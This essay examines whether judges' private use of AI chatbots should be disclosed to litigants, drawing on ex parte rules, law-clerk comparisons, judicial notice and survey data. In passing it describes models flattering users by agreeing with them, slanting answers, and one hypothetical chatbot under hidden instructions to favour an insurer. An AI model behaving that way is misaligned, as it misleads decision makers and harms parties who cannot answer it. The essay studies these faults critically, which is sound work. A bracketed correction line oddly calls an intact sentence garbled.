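# Should AI advice to decision makers be disclosed and open to challenge?

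## What AI advice to a decision maker is, and how much of it there is

AI advice to a decision maker is AI model output that someone with authority over other people reads, and may rely on, when making a particular decision. The decision maker may be a judge, an arbitrator (a private judge appointed by the parties to a dispute), an official or a minister. The advice can range from rewording a sentence to giving an opinion on who should win. Most of what is known about the practice comes from courts, because judges publish their reasons and lawyers check them for mistakes.

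Suppose a homeowner's garden wall falls down after a week of rain. Her insurance covers flood damage but excludes slow deterioration, so the insurer refuses to pay, and she sues. After the hearing, the judge privately asks a chatbot how long waterlogged clay takes to push over a brick wall. It says this takes years. The judge concludes that the wall was failing long before the rain came, and he rules for the insurer in a decision that doesn't mention the chatbot. The homeowner's engineer could have told him that a blocked drain shortens the process to days, and that the homeowner's drain was blocked, but nobody on her side knew he had asked a chatbot.

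Queiroz (2026) reports in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* that a Brazilian judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention it, although the court's internal systems must log the use. Whether the judge should have to tell the parties and let them challenge the AI's answer depends partly on what the judge asked and partly on what court procedure is supposed to guarantee to the losing side.

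### What adversarial procedure offers the losing side

Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries are adversarial. The two sides find the evidence and make the arguments, while the judge mostly listens and then chooses between them. Each side sees what the other puts forward and may object to it, question the witnesses behind it and offer evidence against it. The evidence and argument formally before the judge make up the record, which both sides can see. The judge decides on that record and, in most important cases, gives reasons. The loser may then appeal. The appeal court usually hears no new witnesses and instead checks the record and the reasons for errors.

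Each stage depends on the one before it. A lawyer can cross-examine only on evidence she has heard, and can appeal only against reasoning she can read. The chatbot's answer about clay appeared in neither the record nor the reasons, so an appeal court would see only a judge drawing a sensible inference about an old wall. Mistakes are even harder to correct in arbitration, because courts seldom reconsider whether an arbitrator got the facts right, and the hearing may be the only chance to do so. In civil-law systems such as Brazil's, the judge plays a larger part in gathering evidence, but the parties still read the file and respond to what is in it.

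### Six consultations, from polishing prose to picking the winner

Judges put very different requests to AI models. Six of them, all drawn from the case of the wall, form a rough scale.

1. Polishing prose. The judge has already decided and written, and asks the model to shorten a paragraph. The model supplies only wording, and both sides can read the result in the ruling, though a careless edit may shift what a sentence means.
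2. Finding authorities, that is, the statutes and earlier decisions that bind or guide the court. The judge asks which cases settle who must prove that an exclusion applies. The law is public, so anyone can look up a case that the ruling cites. The case that the search missed is harder to notice.
3. Summarising the record. The judge asks for a digest of the two engineers' testimony. Both sides have the transcript, but the output now concerns the facts of their own dispute, and a judge short of time may read the digest in its place.
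4. Asking what a word ordinarily means. Does "flood" in the policy include water backing up from a drain? Here the answer need not point back to any document that the parties hold. The output is itself the material on which the judge relies.
5. Asking a factual question about the world, like the one about waterlogged clay. The answer adds a fact to the case, and one side may have a witness who would contradict it.
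6. Asking who should win. The model now does the weighing that the law entrusts to the judge, and an error of any of the earlier kinds can sit unseen inside its recommendation.

The further down the list a use is, the more of the decision's content comes from the model rather than the parties, and the harder it is for the loser to tell from the ruling what happened. But uses further down the list are not always more harmful. A summary that leaves out one answer can make a party lose the case, while asking the model who should win harms nobody if the judge has already signed the ruling.

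A summary can leave out something important without the reader noticing, even when every sentence in it is accurate. In *Judging AI*, Xavier Rodriguez (2025), a federal trial judge in Texas, describes testing an AI document platform called Merlin on a trial over Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He asked both Merlin and an intern to summarise how voting from a car at the kerb works. Merlin's summary was fluent, and each point linked to the testimony behind it. The intern noted that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes, but Merlin's summary gave no waiting time, which could matter a good deal in a lawsuit about access to voting. The comparison was uneven, since the intern worked from one witness on one day and Merlin drew on several.

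### How the model's workings affect the advice

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from a range of likely continuations. Most products make that choice partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The answers will usually agree in substance on an easy question, but they may not on a close one, which is the kind people litigate. A judge who asks only once can't tell how much other answers would have differed.

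The wording of a request matters at least as much. After publishing his ruling in the election case, Rodriguez asked Merlin, which ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for findings on one restriction on canvassing. He got twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant; the rest dealt with other provisions and with parties no longer in the case. His second prompt (the text a user gives a model, including instructions and attached documents) named the plaintiffs, defined the disputed provision and asked for facts only. He said he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into it. The attachments may also have influenced the result. The parties disagreed about which legal test applied, and Rodriguez suspected that Merlin used the plaintiffs' test because they had filed more briefs. His explanation is a guess, and no harm followed, since he had reached the same test himself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet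 is now several generations old. Newer models would probably produce a tidier draft, but their answers would still depend on the user's prompt and attachments.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A judge who writes "I think this wall was failing already; am I correct?" is therefore more likely to get a yes than one who asks neutrally. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a judge who worried about AI's inclination to "please" its user. Training material can also slant answers. *Beyond the Anecdotes*, the Cyberjustice Laboratory's April 2026 account of a webinar on judges' use of AI, gives the example of a legal framework for employment discrimination that came out tilted towards the defence. The suggested cause was that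 there is more defence-side commentary online.

AI models can also invent citations, giving a case name, court and date in the proper form for a case that does not exist. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo she had already written herself. Of the 11 cases it cited, 10 were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges in October 2026, and about 80% of those handling civil, family and administrative cases had encountered false or non-existent precedents, according to IANS's *About 80 pct of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). These were precedents that turned up in the judges' cases, not in answers to the judges' own requests. Legal research products reduce the problem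 by searching a database first and answering from what they find, though they still make mistakes. An invented case is easier to catch than the other faults described here, such as slanted framing, because anyone can search for the case and fail to find it.

Finally, companies update and retire models, sometimes without changing the product name. A party who discovers in October what the judge asked in March may be unable to put the question to the same model. An appeal court can look up the edition of a dictionary that a judge used, but it cannot recreate a consultation with an AI model unless someone recorded the prompt, the answer and the model version.

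### What US federal judges report

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work. Regular use was much rarer, with 22.4% using a tool weekly or daily, including 5.4% who used one daily, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Judges preferred AI built into legal research services to general chatbots. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most used (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

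The researchers also asked what the judges used AI for. Their categories fit the six consultations only loosely.

| Consultation | Nearest answer in the survey | Judges choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing prose | Edit documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Finding authorities | Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Summarising the record | Review documents | 15.5% |
| Asking what a word means | No such option | – |
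| Asking a factual question | No such option | – |
| Asking who should win | Inform decisions / make decisions | 4.5% / 1.8% |

The last row represents five judges and two judges, and the questionnaire defined neither phrase. A judge who finds the controlling case through an AI search has surely let AI inform the decision in the ordinary sense, so the 4.5% probably reflects how judges like to describe their work as much as what they do. The questionnaire had no box for using AI on factual questions, but some judges described this in the comments. One wrote "Fact research." Another's chambers use AI for background on controlled substances, technology and investigative techniques. A third uses no AI tools but has a spouse who does and passes on the research.

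As far as the judges know, their staff use AI somewhat more than they do: 39.8% said that others in their chambers use it for legal research, and some said they did not know. A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy.

These numbers are uncertain. With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and that accounts only for random sampling error. It does not account for the nearly four in five judges who did not answer, who may use AI more or less than those who did. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to say anything about appeal courts, and the researchers did not survey state judges, who are most of the judges in the country. Some judges also gave inconsistent answers. When asked what they use AI for, 51% said they do not use it in their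 work, including 15 who had just reported using a listed tool.

The survey's timing may have made judges reluctant to report using AI. The researchers announced the survey by email on 1 December 2025, the same day Bloomberg Government published *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), which describes a judge who blamed an intern's AI use for a flawed opinion. Judges seem more likely to have under-reported their use than to have exaggerated it, and AI tools have improved in the year since.

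[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Under-reporting therefore seems a likelier error than boasting, and a year of better tools has passed since."]

No question asked whether the judges had told the parties.

### What judges say they ask

Judges who talk publicly about AI describe their requests in more detail. Rodriguez told the Washington Post that he uploads the filings before a hearing and gets back a timeline that would take a law clerk up to an hour (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). He may also ask for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks a tool called Learned Hand for the controlling authorities on a subject. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge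 in Florida, has AI analyse the law in the parties' filings and assess whether it is "good law".

All three said they do not rely on AI to decide who wins, but some of their requests come close to that. If a judge asks AI to list the weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument but not the defendant's, the answer is half of an opinion on the merits, and it favours the defendant. The plaintiff's lawyer could answer each point only if the judge raises it at the hearing.

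Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, described AI to the ABA Journal as a "thought partner". In technical cases she asks it what she should ask the litigants, and finds some of the suggestions useful and others junk. Advice used this way becomes a question in open court, where both sides hear it. The Cyberjustice Laboratory describes early adopters who ask AI for a primer on an industry's terms before an expert testifies. This is riskier because, although the primer may sharpen their questions, an error in it could affect how they understand the expert. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, uses AI to search records and summarise testimony but rules out using it for decisions.

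AI appeals to judges mostly because it saves time. Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that it could have cut the wait for his election ruling from ten months to two. But judges who volunteer for interviews are probably among the more careful users, and Wu notes that not all use becomes known.

### Counts from other countries

Brazil has the most figures. In 2024 about half of its judges and court staff reported some experience with generative AI (Justen, 2026). In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, says he moved to a high-volume civil court only because he was willing to build AI into the work, with his team checking everything. The newest figures come from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência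 é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that judges' use of AI has risen sharply and that only 5.5% systematically say when they use it.

Internal records do not reliably fill that gap. The CNJ (2025) noted in December that 28% of courts had no automatic log of AI use in decisions and 44% did not store prompts. Personal accounts made up 20% of the licensing, and a court can hardly log what a judge types into one.

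England and Wales have a policy on AI in the courts but less data on how much judges use it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice, said in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), that he expects AI to be used in every aspect of judges' work and thinks the change is under way. Judges' informal use of AI falls outside any pilot or design process, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026).

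The figures for officials are even coarser because they count institutions. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) reports that AI is used in 59% of Brazil's federal and state public bodies, 94% of the judiciary and 27% of town halls. An agency that translates leaflets with AI counts the same as one whose officials ask a model whether to grant a permit.

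## Is consulting an AI model a private communication with an outsider?

Suppose the judge in the garden wall case had telephoned an engineer with no connection to either side, instead of asking a chatbot, and she had given him the same answer about clay. In the United States, that call would break the rule against ex parte communications, which are communications about a pending case that a judge has with someone else while the parties are absent and unaware. It is less clear that the rule applies to a chatbot, though the homeowner loses the same chance to reply either way.

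### The rule, its reasons and its exceptions

Most federal judges follow the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019). Under Canon 3(A)(4), a judge should not "initiate, permit, or consider ex parte communications" about a pending case, or consider "other communications" about it made outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers. State codes mostly adapt the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct. Its Rule 2.9(A), reprinted in the Judicial Conduct Reporter (2011), has almost the same wording.

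Some lawyers read this rule narrowly, as covering only contact by or for one party, such as a prosecutor telephoning the judge about tomorrow's trial. Others read it as covering contact with anyone who is not taking part in the case, including the engineer. The texts favour the broad reading. The commentary of the Judicial Conference of the United States extends the restriction to "lawyers, law teachers, and others who are not participants in the proceeding". The words "other communications" would also add little if the rule covered only contact by or for a party. The Ohio Code of Judicial Conduct removes the doubt in that state by including that phrase in its definition of an ex parte communication.

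The Judicial Conduct Reporter (2003) gives two reasons for the ban: neither party should have greater access to the judge than the other, and rulings should rest only on information and arguments in the record. A judge's call to a neutral engineer gives neither side better access, but it lets the judge rule on information from outside the record.

A judge may still deal privately with scheduling, and may consult other judges and the court staff whose job is to help decide cases. A federal judge may also take written advice from a "disinterested expert on the law", but must first tell the parties whom he will consult and about what, and must let them object and respond to the advice. The canon has no equivalent for experts on facts, such as the engineer. California has abolished the exception for legal experts. A note to Canon 3 in the California Rules of Court calls such consultations "inconsistent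 with the core tenets of the adversarial system".

A federal judge who receives a forbidden communication about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties its subject matter and let them respond if they ask. In California, the judge must tell them the substance of the communication. The homeowner would learn very little from being told that the judge received information about clay, but she would know what to rebut if she were told that the judge heard that clay takes years.

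### Scher's argument that the rule already applies

Jonathan Scher, a law student at the University of Southern California, argues that judges who consult language models may already be breaking this rule. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, also reports an experiment on how well a model recognises ambiguous legal wording, but the ethical argument does not depend on it. It has four premises:

1. An ex parte communication is any communication between a judge and a third party about a pending case.
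2. Consulting a model is a communication of this kind, because the answer is personal to the user and comes in a conversation, whereas a web page is the same for every reader.
3. No exception applies, since a model is neither court staff nor a disinterested expert on the law.
4. Good intentions are no defence, so it does not matter that the judge was careful and favoured neither side.

Scher concludes that consulting a model is "likely" an ex parte contact if the broad reading is right. He is more cautious about that reading than he needs to be. He infers it from what the drafters of the Model Code may have intended, but it is explicit in the federal commentary. Two cases he cites to show who does not count as an expert on the law also help his argument. A Florida judge asked computer consultants about calculating damages, and a Tennessee judge asked the director of a university department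 what rehabilitation counsellors do. Both judges had gone to an outsider for information, much as a judge goes to a chatbot.

It is a weak objection that a model has no stake in the case and initiates nothing, because the same is true of a law teacher who answers a judge's phone call, and the commentary names law teachers. A better objection is that there may be nobody there to communicate with. Comments in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* and in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's version of Rule 2.9 refer to "other persons who are not participants". A model is not a person, and a disciplinary body that reads its rules strictly could end the inquiry there. But the Model Code dates from 2007, and its drafters had no reason to consider conversational software. The homeowner loses the same chance to reply whether or not her judge was talking to a person.

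### Personal answers and answers about the case

Scher's contrast between models and the internet is weaker. Search engines also tailor results to the user, and many now display AI-written answers beside the links. The guidelines for judges in the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026) give the example of a judge who searches for pictures of a disputed property and also gets AI-generated information about the property. It is hard to say under Scher's test whether this judge read a web page or had a conversation.

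A communication can also be improper without being tailored to the judge, and tailored without being improper. If a campaign group posts the same letter about a pending trial to every judge in the county, each judge has received a forbidden communication. Search results on Westlaw, the legal research service, depend on what the judge typed, and nobody objects.

The rule's wording offers a better dividing line, because it covers communications "concerning" a pending matter. A textbook on retaining walls does not concern the homeowner's case, because its author knew nothing about it. The same is arguably true of an answer to a general question about clay. But if the judge uploads both engineers' reports and asks which is more convincing, the answer concerns this case. The rule would then cover the requests closest to the decision but not general questions. It would therefore miss the wall case,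 where a general question caused the harm, though a separate ban on judges investigating facts may cover it.

### What *In re Kaufman* decided

Scher relies on a West Virginia case for the premise about good intentions. An insurer had put up $20,000 for a child injured in a road accident, and a hospital wanted some of it towards its bills. In December 1990 the hospital's lawyer overslept and missed an emergency hearing. Judge Tod Kaufman then telephoned the hospital's president. Kaufman said he only wanted to make sure the president came to the next hearing, but the president thought the judge was pressing the hospital to drop its claim.

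Justice Brotherton (1992), in *In the Matter of Tod J. Kaufman*, held that the call itself was the breach, however well the judge meant it, and did not settle who was right about the conversation. The state's highest court admonished the judge. Justice Neely (1992) dissented, defending the call and criticising the hospital, which he called a "professional player", for "unsporting conduct".

The case supports Scher's fourth premise but not the others. The hospital was a party with its own lawyer, so the call was ex parte even under the narrow definition Brotherton used, in which only one party takes part in the communication. Intentions matter only once there has been a forbidden contact, and nothing in the case suggests that using a chatbot is one. Under the federal code, a judge's intent may affect whether discipline follows and how severe it is.

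Scher also suggests that the test is whether the contact creates an appearance of impropriety. The West Virginia court treated that as a separate question, finding a breach of the ex parte rule but no breach of Canon 2, which covers impropriety and its appearance. Scher's evidence about appearances is also indirect. He cites research in which people thought human adjudication fairer than machine adjudication, but a judge who asks a model one question and then decides the case is still a human adjudicator.

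### Whether a model could be a legal expert

Scher argues that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are not experts on the law because they were trained on too little case law, lack access to subscription databases and fall out of date between rounds of training. This argument is weaker now that general chatbots can search the web as they answer, since many courts publish their rulings there. Scher limited the argument to non-legal tools, so it doesn't cover AI research products such as Westlaw's.

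Correcting him on this would make the rule more workable, though judges still could not consult models in private. A judge may not consult a model at all if it is an outsider to whom no exception applies, but if it is a legal expert, a federal judge may consult it after giving notice, and the parties may respond to its advice. The exception would be an odd fit for a chatbot, because its drafters were thinking of a named professor who writes one opinion, and a judge can ask a model forty questions in an afternoon. Giving notice before each question would take more time than the model saves.

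### The law clerk comparison

Judges and ethics bodies often compare AI models to law clerks, who are usually young lawyers that research and draft for a judge. According to *West Virginia*, a page in an online tracker of legal AI rules, a 2023 ethics opinion in that state likens AI to a law clerk, allowing judges to use it for research but requiring them to decide cases themselves. If the comparison holds, a federal judge could consult a model without telling the parties. The commentary by the Judicial Conference of the United States allows judges to consult the court staff who help them decide cases and does not require them to notify anyone.

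There are good reasons to compare AI models to law clerks. Clerks find cases, summarize transcripts and write first drafts, which is much of what judges ask of AI. Clerks also make mistakes, hold opinions they picked up at law school and want to please the judge they work for, yet lawyers never cross-examine them. Anyone who objects to AI advice only because it is secret should also object to confidential advice from clerks.

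But judges may talk privately to clerks mainly because of the clerks' position rather than the quality of their work. An August 2025 Michigan opinion applies the same reasoning to referees, court employees who recommend orders to judges. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *New ethics opinion says communications between referees and judicial officers* (2025), the court hires and pays referees, they do not act as advocates, and they have the same ethical duties as judges. A chatbot on a judge's personal account meets only the condition of not acting as an advocate, and even that depends on who built it.

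Suppose the judge's clerk has a brother who works for the insurer. She knows this, has a duty to disclose it and can stay off the case. If she hides it, she may lose her job and perhaps her career. The judge can also ask her where she got the figure for clay, and she can go back and check. A chatbot has no duty to report a conflict and nothing to lose. It can produce an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"* (Browning, 2025) quotes a related point from an order on lawyers' use of AI by Brantley Starr, a Texas federal judge. He wrote that lawyers swear an oath, but these systems are designed by people "who did not have to swear such an oath."

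Also, a clerk with a mistaken belief about clay misleads one judge for a year or two, but a model that makes the same mistake may mislead every judge who consults it. The losing parties have never heard of one another, so they will not notice the pattern.

The clerk exception also has limits, which people who compare chatbots to clerks tend to leave out. A judge must make reasonable efforts to ensure that clerks obey the ban, so a clerk may not telephone the engineer on the judge's behalf. If the ban covers consulting a chatbot, clerks may not consult one either. The Model Code also bars judges from receiving facts outside the record from their staff, while the Hawai'i Revised Code of Judicial Conduct allows it if the judge discloses them to the parties in good time. So even if the chatbot were a clerk, the judge in the wall case could not have kept its answer about clay from the parties.

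A court can bring an AI model closer to the position of a law clerk by choosing the product, writing its standing instructions, checking who owns it, storing the prompts and making a named official responsible for it. Comparing such a system to a clerk is reasonable, at least for legal research and summaries, but the comparison does little to justify a judge's private use of a consumer chatbot. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, advising judges to check AI output much as they check the work of paralegals, law clerks, other staff and attorneys. This is sensible advice about accuracy, but it cannot show that private consultation is proper, because the list includes attorneys, and a judge may not talk privately with the attorneys in a case.

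The table sets out what a judge may do under each comparison.

| If the model counts as | May the judge consult it privately? | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|
| A book or research tool | Yes, on the law | Nothing |
| A law clerk | Yes, but not for facts outside the record | Nothing, or in Hawaii any outside facts |
| An expert on the law | Only after notice, and in California not at all | Who the expert is, the subject and the advice |
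| Any other outsider | No | The subject of the contact, if it happens anyway |

### When the model's maker has an interest in the case

Music publishers have sued Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Suppose the judge in that case asked Claude whether a company may train a model on song lyrics without permission. That exchange looks much more like an ex parte communication, even on the narrow reading, because one of the parties built the adviser and may also run the service the judge is using.

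Information could pass in both directions. The judge's prompt may show which way the judge is leaning, and it goes to a service that a party may control. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines by five judges and a professor, warns that developers may train on what users type or disclose it to others. Many business contracts forbid this, and quite possibly nobody at the company would see the prompt. But the West Virginia court did not ask whether Kaufman's call had changed anything.

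In the other direction, the answer may favour the developer even if nobody planned it. The company chooses the training material and decides which answers to reward, and the model probably learned from the company's public arguments about copyright, among other texts. The parties could test for this by putting the same question to several companies' models, but only if they knew that the judge had asked a model.

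Judges use products made by litigants. A judge can write a ruling against Microsoft in Microsoft Word, and nobody minds, because Word contributes nothing on the merits. Having Claude shorten a paragraph about the hearing date is close to using Word, but asking it about the disputed point of copyright law is different because its answer would bear on the merits.

The rules on conflicts of interest fit this situation badly. Canon 3C generally requires a judge to step aside if the judge, or a spouse or minor child at home, has a financial interest in a party, "however small", so owning one share in the company is enough. The canon does not mention relying on a party's product for advice, although a general clause covers cases in which people might reasonably question the judge's impartiality. The exception for legal experts fits better because it requires the expert to be disinterested. Claude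 would not meet that requirement in a case against Anthropic, regardless of its legal ability.

A company that is not a party to the case can still shape a chatbot's answer. Suppose the chatbot in the wall case belonged to a home repairs website funded by insurers, and had hidden instructions to describe wall failures as gradual unless the user gave evidence of a sudden cause. It might never state anything false, but its answers would favour the insurer on the one fact in dispute. Rule 2.4 of the Model Code, on outside influences, could apply here. The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* raises that rule for judges who rely on a program that gives an opinion on legal policy.

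The homeowner could object to this chatbot only if she knew which one it was. The product's name is therefore worth disclosing even if the judge discloses nothing else, because the parties can then look for a conflict of interest that the judge may not know about.

### The six consultations under the rule

The ex parte comparison fits some of the six consultations much better than others. We can see this by imagining a human outsider doing the model's work.

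A judge who asked a novelist friend to polish a draft ruling would probably break the rule against private communications with outsiders, if the rule is read broadly. Nobody thinks using a grammar checker breaks it, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court calls such tools noncontroversial in its guidelines for lawyers. If an AI model supplies only wording, neither reason for the ban applies, so using the model is not comparable to consulting an outsider.

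Using AI to find legal authorities is harder to classify. A judge may search a legal database freely but may not privately ask a professor which cases decide the point. An AI research tool is like the database when it lists cases and like the professor when it explains what they mean. The parties can check any case the ruling cites, so secrecy does less harm here than on a question of fact.

A human outsider who summarised the testimony for the judge would be communicating about the pending case, which the broad reading forbids. A law clerk could properly do the same work. Comparing an AI model to a clerk is most persuasive for this task, because everything in the summary should come from the record. The comparison is weaker if the judge reads the summary instead of the transcript, because the parties would not know what the summary left out.

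When a judge asks an AI model what a word means, whether that counts as consulting an outsider depends largely on the prompt. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case and published the answer in his opinion. Asking that question is close to looking the word up in a dictionary. If the judge in the wall case had described the blocked drain and asked whether the damage was a "flood" under the policy, he would have been asking for an opinion on the homeowner's claim.

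The reasons behind the rule apply fully to the factual question about clay, and no exception would let the judge call the engineer privately. The rule's wording applies less clearly, because the judge never mentioned the case. Rule 2.9(C), which bars judges from investigating facts themselves, fits more directly.

Asking a model who should win is the clearest case, because the answer concerns only the pending matter. A judge who privately asked a law professor the same question would be in serious trouble. Judges may ask one another, but they are all bound by the same ethical duties, and under the comments published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, they should avoid discussing a case with any judge who has been disqualified from it. The parties have no comparable safeguards when a judge consults a model.

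### What ethics bodies have decided

In May 2024, a team working for the state chief justices and court administrators wrote, in guidance from the NCSC (2024), that AI material "could arguably be viewed" as outside information improperly entering the decision. The team based this on the phrase "other communications". The guidance predates Scher's article and is just as tentative, and it does not settle the question.

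Browning counted only two judicial ethics opinions on AI by spring 2025. Gray (2024) identifies the first two as Michigan's and West Virginia's, both from 2023. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* connects the ex parte rule with disclosure, but says only that local rules may require judges to disclose AI use. In December 2025 the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board recommended that judges track their use of AI and noted that they did not yet have a duty to disclose it. The board discussed competence, supervision and impartiality but did not mention Rule 2.9.

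The Rhode Island Supreme Court discussed Rule 2.9 in its advisory guidelines of June 2026. The court treats the danger as outside facts getting into AI output, and tells judges to check for them and take "appropriate remedial steps". It also accepts that judges may use AI for legal research, summarising testimony and, with extreme caution, drafting. That would make little sense if the court regarded every consultation with AI as a forbidden communication.

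The guidelines for lawyers in the same order compare consulting AI to reading a treatise, searching a database or questioning an outside expert. A lawyer may do all three, so it doesn't matter for lawyers which comparison is right. It does matter for a judge, who may read a treatise or search a database but may not question an outside expert in private.

The choice matters most in California, where judges may not privately consult legal experts even after giving notice. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025), the state's judicial council adopted a rule in July 2025 that lets judges use AI "for adjudicative tasks". The council left questions of judicial ethics to the state Supreme Court. If that court decided that a model giving legal advice is a legal expert, its decision would forbid much of what the council's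 rule allows.

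## Is an AI answer a fact taken from outside the record?

The ban on private communications may not cover the question about clay, but the judge in the wall case still decided partly on a fact that neither side had put in evidence. American courts can accept such facts through judicial notice, which strictly limits which facts qualify and gives the parties a right to respond.

### What Rule 201 allows

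Judicial notice is a court's acceptance of a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. For example, a party doesn't have to call a witness to prove that 4 September 2023 was a Monday. *Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs judicial notice in federal courts, and many states have copied it. Under the rule, as reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Article II. Judicial Notice (Rule 201)*, a fact qualifies if people in the trial court's territory generally know it or if the judge can look it up in "sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Judges may take notice on their own initiative and at any stage of the case.

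When a judge takes judicial notice of a fact in a civil trial, the judge must tell the jury to accept it as conclusive, though a criminal jury may reject it. A party who asks in time may therefore argue about whether the court should notice the fact and what exactly the fact is. If the judge took notice without warning, the party can still insist on a hearing afterwards. According to vLex's *§ 44.04 Procedural Issues*, part of an evidence treatise, due process requires this opportunity. But a party can ask for a hearing only if she knows that the judge has taken notice of a fact.

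The chatbot's claim that clay takes years to push over a wall fails both tests. Most people don't know how long it takes, and the homeowner's engineer would have disputed the claim. If the judge had announced that he planned to take notice of it, he would soon have heard about the blocked drain.

### The facts that the rule leaves alone

Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, introduced the term in 1942 for facts about the parties and their dispute, such as who did what, when and why. He contrasted them with legislative facts, the general facts a court uses to decide what the law is.

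vLex's *§ 44.02 Adjudicative and Legislative Facts* illustrates the second kind with *Hawkins v. United States*, a case from 1958. The Supreme Court kept an old rule that let a criminal defendant stop his wife from testifying against him. It assumed that such testimony would probably "destroy almost any marriage". Nobody had proved this, and the claim wasn't about Mr and Mrs Hawkins in particular.

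The drafters of Rule 201 deliberately left out legislative facts, citing "fundamental differences" between legislative and adjudicative facts. The reasons came from Davis, who argued that parties know more than anyone else about their own affairs, so a court should not find facts about them without hearing from them. Parties have no such advantage on general questions about marriage or markets. Davis also thought that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could rely only on indisputable facts, because few facts that matter to policy are indisputable. The drafters of Minnesota's version agreed, according to a committee note published by the Minnesota Legislature.

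This freedom lets courts base law on mistaken beliefs. The Supreme Court gave up most of the *Hawkins* rule in 1980, reasoning that if a wife is willing to testify against her husband, there is probably little left of the marriage to save. The change took 22 years, but lawyers could at least challenge the assumption behind the rule because the 1958 opinion stated it openly.

Whether a fact is adjudicative depends on how the court uses it. The behaviour of wet clay would be a legislative fact if a court were deciding what builders in general must do about drainage. The judge in the wall case used it to decide why one wall fell, which makes it adjudicative.

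Rule 201 doesn't regulate the background knowledge that every judge and juror applies. When a witness mentions a car, for example, nobody demands proof that she doesn't mean a railway carriage. The judge might answer that he was only applying this kind of knowledge, but he asked because he did not know how long clay takes.

### Posner's research in a prisoner's case

Judges were arguing about facts from outside the record long before chatbots existed. The best-known dispute is the Seventh Circuit's *Jeffrey Rowe v. Rose Vaisvilas, et al* (2015), usually called *Rowe v. Gibson*. Rowe, an Indiana prisoner with acid reflux, sued because the prison would not let him take Zantac with his meals. He had no lawyer or expert. The trial judge ruled against him without a trial, relying on an affidavit from a prison doctor who was one of the defendants.

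On appeal, Judge Richard Posner did his own research online. He concluded that Rowe's twice-daily pills would wear off long before some of his meals, and he looked up the doctor on Healthgrades, a website about physicians. The ABA Journal's *Dissenter blasts Posner's Internet research in inmate's suit over acid reflux treatment* quotes him asking whether there was "no room for anything in between" the high standard for judicial notice and the low standard for testimony that the other side can cross-examine. He thought it unjust that a "muddled affidavit" should defeat a prisoner who had no means of contesting it.

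Judge David Hamilton dissented, calling the decision "an unprecedented departure from the proper role of an appellate court" (Mondaq, *Judicial Internet Research*). He predicted that it would become "Exhibit A" in the debate over judges' own factual research (Bayer 2015, *When Judges Rely on Their Own Online Research*). The third judge, Ilana Rovner, agreed with Posner's result but not with his research. Posner may not have needed the research, because the trial judge had failed to credit Rowe's own statements about his pain, which were enough to send the case back (Bayer 2016, slides also titled *When Judges Rely on Their Own Online Research*). The defendants asked the full court to rehear the appeal, complaining that they had had no notice of the online evidence. The court split 4–4, so the decision stood (Foley & Lardner, *Split Circuit*).

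Posner's research is easier to defend than the question about clay because he published what he had found, and because his ruling reopened a factual dispute instead of ending one, so the defendants could still answer him at trial. But Hamilton was right about the timing. Posner could have told both sides what he had read and asked for comments before ruling. A prisoner without a lawyer might have struggled to reply, but a court can recruit a lawyer for him or appoint a neutral expert. Martin (2015), in *"Googling" Your Way to Justice*, calls the research "not an entirely permissible use" of the internet and proposes that courts take notice of certain facts early in a case to help vulnerable litigants without lawyers.

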